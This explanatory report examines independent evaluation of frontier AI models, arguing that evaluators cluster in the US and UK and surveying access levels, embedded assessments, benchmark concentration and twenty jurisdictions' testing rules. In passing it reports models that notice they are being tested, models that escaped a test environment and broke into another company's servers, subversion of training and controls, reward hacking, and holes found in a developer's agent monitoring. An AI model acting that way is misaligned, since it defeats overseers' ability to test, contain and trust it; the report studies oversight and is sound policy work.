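# Who Evaluates AI Models: The Concentration of Independent Evaluators in a Few English-Speaking Countries and Ways to Widen the Pool

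## What independent AI evaluation is and why the evaluator's location matters

Third-party evaluation is testing of an AI model or system by a body other than its developer. Most public debate about it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop these models, test them and publish the results in system cards, reports that describe each model's tests and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) compares system cards to a company's financial statements. Outsiders rely on them, but much of the evidence behind them is confidential, so someone outside the company needs to examine that evidence and report on it.

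Research nonprofits, private firms and government bodies known as AI institutes all carry out independent AI evaluations. Few of them evaluate frontier models, and those that do are mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, while people and governments all over the world depend on their findings.

### From scope to published report

At the start of an evaluation, the evaluator and developer negotiate which risks the tests will cover, which version of the model the evaluator gets and for how long, and what the evaluator may publish afterwards. According to Brundage and colleagues, they almost always put these terms in a confidential contract, written new for each engagement, that regulators and the public seldom see.

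Next the evaluator works out how a model could contribute to a particular harm and chooses tasks relevant to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the government body's first year of testing, explains that staff design the tests, fix the scoring rules and draft the report before they receive the model, because by then its release is often close. The institute plans to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the write-up. If a result is worrying or surprising, slower work follows. Specialists probe the model by hand, or researchers measure whether people do a task better with the model's help than with an internet search.

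The capture-the-flag challenge, a common test of hacking ability, shows how this works for a dangerous capability. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system. It gives the model a set of tools and a program that reports the result of each action back to the model, then instructs it to find the flag. The model may have to combine several steps that a human intruder would also take. Scoring is automatic because the model either produces the flag or does not. Partial credit for intermediate steps indicates how close a failed attempt came. The evaluator then compares the score with those of human testers or other models.

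The score still needs interpretation. One question that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists for reviewers is whether such exercises measure real offensive capability or only skill at puzzles. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may not have drawn it out with the right instructions, tools or extra training. The AI Security Institute did not claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a determined attacker could, and it considered the science too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe.

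At the end of an evaluation, some evaluators publish their own findings. Others are mentioned only in the developer's system card, which often gives little detail about their methods and sometimes doesn't name them.

### What each kind of access lets an evaluator find

How much an evaluator can find depends on how much access it has to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three levels.

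| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can find | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Dangerous abilities that show in the answers, and prompts that get round the safeguards; results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting | Low, unless the developer also supplies a version without safeguards |
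| Grey-box | See the probabilities the model gives to possible next words and some of its internal activity; train it further on the evaluator's own data | More exact estimates of ability; harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning does not bring out | The evaluator could work out the model's size and architecture |
| White-box | See and alter the model's full internal activity; train it further towards any objective | Hidden abilities or behaviour that questioning misses entirely; internal signs of, for example, lying | The evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model |

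Researchers disagree on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Charnock and colleagues classify seeing a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) as black-box access and further training (fine-tuning) as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues classify seeing the chain of thought as grey-box access and put custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, source code and internal documents. Saying that an evaluator had grey-box access therefore tells readers little without a list of what the evaluator received.

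Much of an evaluation depends on access that doesn't expose a model's internals, such as access to a helpful-only model or to the chain of thought. A helpful-only model is a version without the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator can use it to check whether a model that doesn't explain an attack is refusing or lacks the ability. The chain of thought has become important because models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 among several models that speculated about this in their reasoning. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave in use, and an evaluator who sees only the final answers may miss that suspicion.

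Most evaluators have had little time and have worked with black-box access through an API (a remote connection to the developer's servers). Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less.

A few evaluators have since had much deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first embedded assessors, outsiders with access inside a developer similar to an employee's. In March 2026 one staff member of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating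 how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The chief executives of both developers have committed to hosting more such work. Embedded assessors typically work in the developer's offices, though in theory they could work remotely. Evaluators who can put staff in San Francisco, where both companies have their headquarters, are therefore better placed to get the deepest access.

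### Models and the systems built on them

Testing a frontier model differs from auditing a system in use. Suppose a hospital buys software that uses a frontier model to summarise patients' notes. A model evaluator may have tested whether the model can help somebody make a weapon or whether it deceives its users. The hospital's auditor wants to know whether the summaries leave out allergies, whether they are worse for patients who speak a minority language, and whether the doctors check them. The auditor needs access to the hospital's records and staff more than to the model's internals, and the findings apply to that software in that hospital.

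Brundage and colleagues regard both kinds of work as necessary. In their view, an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system, and a check on the model must be paired with assessments of how it behaves in particular high-risk settings. (They use "audit" more broadly than usual, to mean a deep review of a whole developer, including its security and decision-making.) The audit trade is much larger than the field of frontier evaluation. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 British government study that counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the United Kingdom, 84 of them specialists, whereas Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of private evaluators and government agencies at the frontier.

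An auditor clearly has to know the hospital being audited, but it is less obvious why location matters for an evaluator who can reach a model over the internet.

### What independence requires

An evaluator can be outside a company and still depend on it. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, released a first common standard, AEF-1, subtitled "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

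*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's four requirements. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can also examine its internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must be free to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. It must also be open about its methods.

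SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write AEF-1, has published how it meets these conditions. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, discloses which versions it received, and states in its public report if its access was too limited. It accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers see the report before publication and can mark confidential business information for redaction, but they may not remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

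All of this still depends on the developer's consent. METR runs on donations, but the companies it assesses supply its model access and usage credits. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier engagements had allowed, but the companies could offer less next time.

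AEF-1 also assumes that the evaluator can get access. Adan and colleagues add two conditions: the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts. They distinguish control over what a test measures (design authority) from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it requires (infrastructure authority). An evaluator may be entirely free to publish but have no secure means of running its next test.

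### Why location might matter

None of AEF-1's main conditions concerns the country where an evaluator works. There are four reasons to think the country still matters, and evidence could support or undermine each.

The most concrete reason location matters is legal reach. A regulator can license, inspect or penalise an organisation on its own territory far more easily than one abroad. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body with the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation, but if a government relies on foreign evaluators, another country may hold that power. Similarly, a law that shields good-faith testers from lawsuits protects them only in the courts that apply it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that particularly serious concerns go to "an appropriate government body" if other mechanisms fail. For a model with users in a hundred countries, it is unclear which government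 that should be. However, the evaluator's location might hardly matter if a regulator wrote its conditions into a contract or placed obligations on the developer instead of the evaluator.

A government with jurisdiction over an evaluator can also restrict what it shares. Evaluators must obey export controls, which SecureBio names among the laws it follows, and those who handle classified material must obey secrecy rules. A government could use these powers to stop an evaluator from sharing findings on cyberattacks, for example, with another state. State institutes are more exposed because the government also sets their budgets and priorities. If nearly all capable evaluators answer to two allied governments, a decision in Washington or London could cut everyone else off from their findings. The strength of this argument depends on how governments have behaved.

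Evaluators also differ in the languages and harms they understand. In a joint exercise by national AI institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. An evaluator who didn't know the language or local scams would be less likely to think of such tasks, or to notice a wrong answer. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to specify the contexts to which their results apply, and results from English-language tests may not apply far beyond English. Location matters less for some dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, which vary little from place to place. An institute in London can also hire Kiswahili speakers.

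An evaluator's location can also affect whether its findings are trusted, and a finding is of little use if the people who have to act on it do not believe it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that evaluations of another country's AI systems could calm a race between states by building confidence that all parties are keeping to an agreement to move slowly. This would require evaluators that both sides accept, and a rival government might not trust an American organisation's evaluation of an American model. Friendly governments may care much more about an evaluator's competence than its nationality.

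### Why a small pool might be preferable

There may also be good reason to concentrate evaluators in a few countries. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few people combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology or cybersecurity. New institutes in many countries would compete for these specialists, and each might end up with too little expertise to contradict a developer. Brundage and colleagues, drawing on the history of aviation safety, warn that overseers without technical expertise of their own risk becoming "rubber stamps". It is an open question how much, and how quickly, training could increase the number of specialists.

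Unreleased models need protection as well. Every additional evaluator is another organisation that thieves could break into or that could leak a model by accident, and a stolen helpful-only model would answer requests that the public version refuses. The AI Security Institute gives its staff only the access their role requires and uses code names for the companies and for each pre-release test. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to demonstrate their security before they receive privileged access, which small or new organisations may find hard. But Charnock and colleagues note that even fairly deep access can run through an API, so the model never leaves the developer's servers. They also warn that an evaluator that works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. A small pool of evaluators could make this danger worse.

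The remaining argument concerns consistent methods. Evaluators differ in the threats they consider, how they score answers and what they count as a dangerous capability, and Brundage and colleagues consider comparisons between their results difficult or even meaningless. If a few evaluators ran the same tests on every model, readers could compare the results across companies and over time. Many evaluators might achieve this too if they agreed on methods. The ten-member network of national institutes is working towards that, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) presents shared approaches as a basis for trust across borders. Uniform methods have a drawback, though, because, as the Frontier Model Forum itself acknowledges, confidence in a model's safety grows when several independent parties reach similar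 conclusions by different methods.

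## Who evaluates frontier models and where they are based

Developers have mostly chosen their outside evaluators from a short list. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what eight developers disclosed about outside testing of their leading 2025 models. OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5: six private organisations, the American and British AI institutes, and Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft builds its own models and has a large stake in OpenAI, so its team is not independent of OpenAI. Anthropic named two evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

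The other companies disclosed less. Google paid outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them, and its own staff wrote up the results. xAI reported commissioning outside tests of Grok 4, with access lasting more than five weeks, but readers cannot tell who the testers were or how well they used the time. OpenAI's testers had three weeks at most, but readers know who they were and can read METR's full report on GPT-5. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba mentioned no outside evaluators. The Chinese developer Z.ai named a body under China's industry ministry.

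Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced closer arrangements with some of the same evaluators and a few new ones. Ten private organisations appear in these disclosures and announcements.

| Evaluator | Headquarters | Speciality | Main funding | Developers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | San Francisco Bay Area, US | AI agents that act against their developer's wishes; automation of AI research | Donations; free model access from developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
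| Apollo Research | London, UK | Deception and covert sabotage by models | Philanthropic grants at first; also sells monitoring software | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Transluce | San Francisco Bay Area, US | White-box evaluation; quality of developers' own tests | Donations | OpenAI |
| Goodfire | San Francisco Bay Area, US | Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Private investors, including Anthropic | OpenAI |
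| Redwood Research | San Francisco Bay Area, US | Monitoring and control of untrusted AI agents | Philanthropic grants | OpenAI |
| FAR.AI | San Francisco Bay Area, US | Ways round safeguards | Mainly philanthropic grants | OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Cambridge, Massachusetts, US | Biological weapons | Mainly philanthropic grants | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Gray Swan | Pittsburgh, US | Ways round safeguards; hidden instructions that hijack a model | Private investors; clients' fees | OpenAI |
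| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Tel Aviv, Israel | Hacking ability | Private investors; clients' fees | OpenAI |
| Accenture | Dublin, Ireland | General consultancy, new to frontier evaluation | Clients' fees | Anthropic |

Seven of the ten evaluators are American, and five of those are in or near San Francisco. The last column covers only relationships that appear in these disclosures, so it probably understates how many developers each evaluator serves. The list also leaves out the many academics and companies that test models after release without the developer's help.

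Evaluators' money generally comes from philanthropy and AI companies, as Brundage and colleagues describe, and one organisation may take both. Epoch AI, a small American nonprofit that builds tests of AI ability, lists among its larger clients two developers (OpenAI and Google DeepMind), an evaluator (METR) and a regulator (the European Union's AI Office). All four have paid it for advice or tests.

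One of those contracts shows how a developer's money can affect a test. Epoch approached several possible funders for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, before taking OpenAI's money. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. OpenAI can see all the problems and solutions except for 50 that Epoch holds back. It could in principle prepare a model for the other 250, but its rivals could not, so the 50 hidden questions give a fairer comparison between companies.

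### What system cards reveal about evaluators and funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran about 166, a little over two per card. The same outsiders appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from companies whose models they help evaluate.

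The study also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding. The concentration is significantly greater than it would be if funders had picked evaluators at random, which rules out luck but not harmless causes. For example, few donors may be interested in this work, and competent evaluators attract repeat grants.

The figures depend on disclosure, so the map leaves out the names of outside testers whom Google doesn't identify and funders whom evaluators keep private. Counting evaluations also gives an automated test that takes an afternoon the same weight as a month of expert probing. The 68 percent is therefore the internal share of cited tests, which may differ from the internal share of useful evidence. Still, for about two-thirds of the tests reported in system cards, the evaluator is based where the developer is.

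*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* recommends more transparency, a wider base of funders and stronger institutions to bridge the gaps between groups. A wider base of funders would not necessarily lead to evaluators in more countries. For example, ten new American donors could make METR less dependent on any single donor without helping anyone start an evaluator in Jakarta.

### A few hundred specialists

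In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI. They based this on public information about the main organisations: 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute and considerably fewer resources at its American counterpart. The figures are rough and nearly a year old. They exclude conventional security auditors, who are much more numerous but have done far less work on risks specific to AI, such as attacks that exploit how a model learns.

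These small staff sizes matter more now that evaluators place people inside companies. METR has six staff at Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. Based on the January figures, six people make up 12 to 29 percent of METR's workforce and 30 to 40 percent of Apollo's. Both organizations may have grown since, but neither could easily give five more developers the same attention.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind the AEF-1 standard, is just as concentrated. Its eight founding members were:

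- METR, SecureBio and Transluce;
- RAND, a large policy research institute;
- AVERI, which promotes auditing of frontier developers and employs Miles Brundage;
- a group at Princeton University known as HAL, which tests AI agents;
- the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say over AI;
- Meridian Labs.

All eight are in the United States and the United Kingdom. The list does not cover the whole field, since Apollo, FAR.AI and Irregular were not on it, but the forum already has influence outside those countries because the European AI Office has endorsed its standard.

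Brundage and colleagues suggest that the pattern may come from a shortage of evaluators in other countries more than from a lack of political support for evaluation. Their evidence is that a risk framework from a Shanghai laboratory mentions third-party auditing, but a mention in one document is weak evidence of demand. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why evaluators are scarce elsewhere. One likely reason is that the developers are in California. People who know the staff of a frontier company, or used to work there, find it easier to negotiate access.

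### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. First, a model can do serious harm while it is still in internal use, such as by tampering with its successor's training. Apollo points to the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development than outsiders usually see a model. Second, the danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by questioning a model. Third, models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

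METR's staff began work inside Anthropic in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises them access like an employee's and leaves it to METR to publish the results. They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and who hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

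Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

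Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where it matters most. A regulator in Brussels or Brasília cannot examine the evidence and reach its own view. Before evaluators were embedded, a second evaluator with access to the public model could try to repeat some of the first one's tests. Embedded work is much more informative but harder for others to check, so it matters more that people in many countries trust the few organisations that do it.

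OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the training or controls that keep it in line. They will examine whether training rewards it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in the company's own use of its models, and whether a model's reasoning would give it away.
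- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It may set its own priorities within that run and sample versions of the model saved along the way.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks of on-site work on the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring).
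- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

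Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, although he approves of the four choices and notes that OpenAI did all of this voluntarily. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since a team that writes mainly for the developer's own researchers is more like a consultant than an auditor.

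OpenAI's protocols call for a secure environment on its own site, and evaluators from Nairobi or São Paulo would usually need American visas to work there. This would give the American government a say in who evaluates an American model, even if the evaluators answered to another state.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic joined with the consultancy Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture has offices around the world and could in principle bring evaluation to many more countries, provided that its staff there design tests rather than only run ones written in California.

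But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models, and a damaging report on Claude could hurt those sales. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar conflict at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron before its collapse. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was partly checking work it had helped design and risked losing a lucrative client. Accenture's position differs because its consulting income comes largely from Anthropic's customers rather than from Anthropic. The nonprofits in the table have less to lose commercially.

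### Who writes the benchmarks

Evaluators often use tests that someone else wrote. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models by the same standard. Its designers decide what counts as success, so where they are based could matter even if the people who run the test are elsewhere.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, studied a public registry of 248 benchmarks. They estimated each benchmark's influence from how often researchers cited it and how many software developers bookmarked its code, then divided the credit among its authors' institutions. Three institutions held nearly half of the total influence, and the leading one held about 31 percent, while the most prolific model developer had released about 17 percent of the models in the sample. Google, Microsoft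 and Stanford University had the most connections to benchmarks and their authors, so companies that build models also shape the tests others use to judge them.

The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83 percent of the benchmarks. Canada came next, and no other country produced more than 25. Cebrian and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.89, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one party has everything), for both countries' output and institutions' influence. A robustness check in the same study starts from 0.675, so the figure is better taken as a sign of heavy concentration than as an exact measurement.

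The results should also be treated with caution because the team asked a language model to infer each author's institution and country from the paper's title and year, and did not reconcile different names for the same institution. The registry favours well-documented projects in English, so it probably misses some regional work. Only 13 of the 134 benchmarks that met the study's criteria deal explicitly with fairness or bias, and four with toxic language. Most of the 134 measure general ability, and an evaluator could not use them to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

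Given those limits, the study suggests that benchmark writing is concentrated, but not only in English-speaking countries. Chinese researchers write influential tests, and Tsinghua and Peking universities are among the ten best-connected institutions. Yet American developers have not named any Chinese organisation as an evaluator. This fits the distinction Adan and colleagues draw between design authority and infrastructure authority, since researchers in many places can write a test but few can run it on an unreleased model.

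Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how a few benchmarks come to dominate. In their model, evaluators arrive one at a time, and each either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one. They are more likely to pick popular benchmarks, but a penalty makes overused ones less attractive. When almost nobody published new benchmarks, one benchmark dominated however severe the penalty was. When the rate rose to about one new benchmark per 10,000 steps, concentration fell sharply, and changing the penalty made little difference.

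The result supports paying for new benchmarks over discouraging the use of old ones. It is only suggestive, though, because the simulation has no countries, languages or budgets, and it was designed so that popular benchmarks become more popular. Concentration in the model would also fall if the new benchmarks came from the same three countries.

### Measuring concentration by country

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. Applied to countries, the index is the sum of the squares of each country's share of the evaluators. It is 1 if all the evaluators are in one country, and it approaches 0 as they spread evenly over many.

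Of the ten organisations in the table, seven have their headquarters in the United States and one each in the United Kingdom, Israel and Ireland:

(7/10)² + (1/10)² + (1/10)² + (1/10)² = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52

Dividing 1 by the index gives an intuitive equivalent. A value of 0.52 is about what two countries with equal shares would produce.

Now suppose that one new evaluator opens in Kenya and another in Brazil. There are then twelve organisations in six countries:

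(7/12)² + 5 × (1/12)² = 49/144 + 5/144 = 0.375

The index falls by more than a quarter, and the equivalent number of countries with equal shares rises from 1.9 to 2.7. Two small offices could produce this change just by registering, before they had tested anything.

Where evaluators are based is a poor guide to which of them can access a model. Three of OpenAI's four embedded assessors are American and one is British, which gives a concentration index of (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. The new evaluators in Kenya and Brazil would change this figure only if OpenAI gave them access. An index weighted by access would be more informative, but nobody publishes the contracts needed to calculate it.

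An organisation's headquarters can be a misleading guide to where its evaluators work. Accenture counts as Irish, although its staff who evaluate Claude may well work in San Francisco. Apollo counts as British, although six of its staff work in OpenAI's offices. Weighting each organisation by its total staff would be even more misleading, because Accenture employs hundreds of thousands of people and Ireland would appear to dominate the field.

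The score also depends on the choice of categories. Someone worried that two allied governments could cut others off from evaluators' findings might count the United States and the United Kingdom as one bloc. The original ten would then score (8/10)² + (1/10)² + (1/10)² = 0.66. Someone worried about language might count the staff who can write and score tests in Portuguese or Kiswahili, wherever they live. When counting by country, an evaluator in Nairobi that ran American tests with an American donor's money would count as fully Kenyan, though it would add little variety of judgement.

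### Whether evaluators and developers think alike

Some critics argue that the main problem is a shared outlook, which moving evaluators to other countries would not fix. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have a conflict of interest.

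Careers and money also connect evaluators to developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund Apollo Research early on, had earlier given a large grant to OpenAI. People who trained in the same places, know one another and rely on some of the same donors may share the same concerns and overlook the same dangers, even if nobody pressures them.

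Gyges also makes two objections unrelated to outlook: METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank supervisor answers to the state and the bank cannot remove them. More staff and a legal right of access would meet both objections even if every evaluator still came from the same social circle.

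Defenders can point out that friendship evidently did not stop METR from finding holes in Anthropic's monitoring that the company had not known about, or from publishing the fact that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence from a later report. But a company benefits from learning about holes in its monitoring. A finding that made it miss a release date or lose a major customer would be a stricter test of an evaluator's independence.

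The ties can also be defended on practical grounds, because few people outside the companies have ever trained or studied a frontier model. An evaluator that refused to hire former employees would lose much of the available expertise. Financial regulators recruit from banks for similar reasons. Brundage and colleagues would manage the conflict of interest by requiring disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's pilot includes versions of both. Neither measure addresses friendships between evaluators and developers or the assumptions they share.

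Those assumptions are clearest in the choice of risks. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators with non-public access concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers and on deception by models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely decide what outsiders assess and how to interpret the results, and that such evaluation serves developers more than the organisations and people who use AI.

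Academics and campaign groups have long audited AI systems for discrimination and other everyday harms, so these risks are being studied, but usually without special access. Access to unreleased models and internal records matters most for evaluating weapons and sabotage risks. That does not explain why scholars of discrimination so rarely get the same access, since training data and internal records would help them too.

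People who want frontier development to stop make almost the opposite complaint, that evaluation lets a company carry on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that the model is safe. Evaluators can answer that laws restricting developers will need competent people to enforce them, and that those people must gain experience before the laws take effect. Both sides fear catastrophe, but they disagree about what evaluators should do about it.

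Distance from California does not by itself produce a different outlook. Irregular, in Israel, specialises in hacking, which American evaluators and developers also treat as a priority. The Collective Intelligence Project starts from the views of the public, yet it belongs to the same forum as METR and falls within the same two countries. A developer could test whether evaluators' backgrounds affect their conclusions by giving the same confidential evidence to two evaluators with different ties, training and funders, and publishing both sets of conclusions. Anthropic's evidence on how fast AI is accelerating its research would suit this test because METR thought it could be interpreted in many ways.

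## What twenty jurisdictions' rules say about who must test

Developers can pick their own evaluators, or use none, because few governments require outside testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of places that mostly import frontier models. It covered the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Germany, France, the European Union, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria, Canada, Brazil, Peru, Chile and Australia. By outside estimates, no company headquartered in any of them had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere build general-purpose models but have not passed that threshold.

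### How the researchers chose and coded the rules

The team picked twenty jurisdictions from nine regional groupings, partly based on which languages its members could read, so the results describe only those twenty. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites in June and July 2026. They included a law, guideline, strategy or bill if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI), or if it directed someone to address a risk specific to such models. Rules on AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction or that people cannot control qualified automatically. The researchers left out companies' voluntary commitments, as well as rules on defence and national security, many of which are secret.

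This produced 101 documents. The researchers made a record for each section that dealt with risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting. A section counted as an evaluation provision only if it directed an identifiable actor to measure or check something and specified what. An instruction merely to hold an annual audit did not qualify. For each section, they recorded the type of test, when it takes place, who performs it and whether the tester is independent of the party being tested.

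The team also recorded where it found no rule. A researcher could enter a "confirmed absence" only after completing the search and sending the results to an outside expert who knew of nothing further. Unfinished searches had a separate label, to distinguish governments without a rule from those that had not been fully checked. Of the 587 records, 205 are confirmed absences. South Africa's records are all absences because its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

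Counting by section can give a long guideline more weight than a short statute. The state of New South Wales alone accounts for 13 evaluation provisions, more than twice as many as all the binding law in the sample. The study also covers only the wording of rules, and practice may be stricter or laxer.

### How seldom the rules require an outsider

Schwab and colleagues found 136 evaluation provisions in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. They found none in Peru, South Africa, Switzerland or Taiwan, although the study's summary table shows some coverage for Taiwan. Ninety provisions allow self-assessment, in which the organisation that builds or uses a system also tests it. Thirty allow an independent third party to do the testing. Some provisions offer a choice between the two, so fewer than 30 may require a third party.

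Self-assessment appears in about two-thirds of the provisions, close to the 68 percent of tests in system cards that developers ran themselves. One figure counts provisions and the other counts tests, but these rules give developers little reason to change how they test.

Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and the rest are in guidance, strategies or draft laws. Two of the six set up institutions without requiring a test. Under a third, the EU's AI Office checks certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on sale. Under a fourth, Brazil's National Council of Justice requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used in courts. The other two are Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act on AI.

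Most of the provisions also name a type of test without setting a pass mark. Safety testing is the most common, with 21 mentions, but the texts usually don't specify which benchmark to use or what counts as failure. A company could comply by choosing an easy test and passing it by its own standard. Only two provisions in the sample call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

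### Whether South Korea binds developers

Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about South Korea. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in their chapter on evaluation they treat Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. The Act's wording better supports the abstract.

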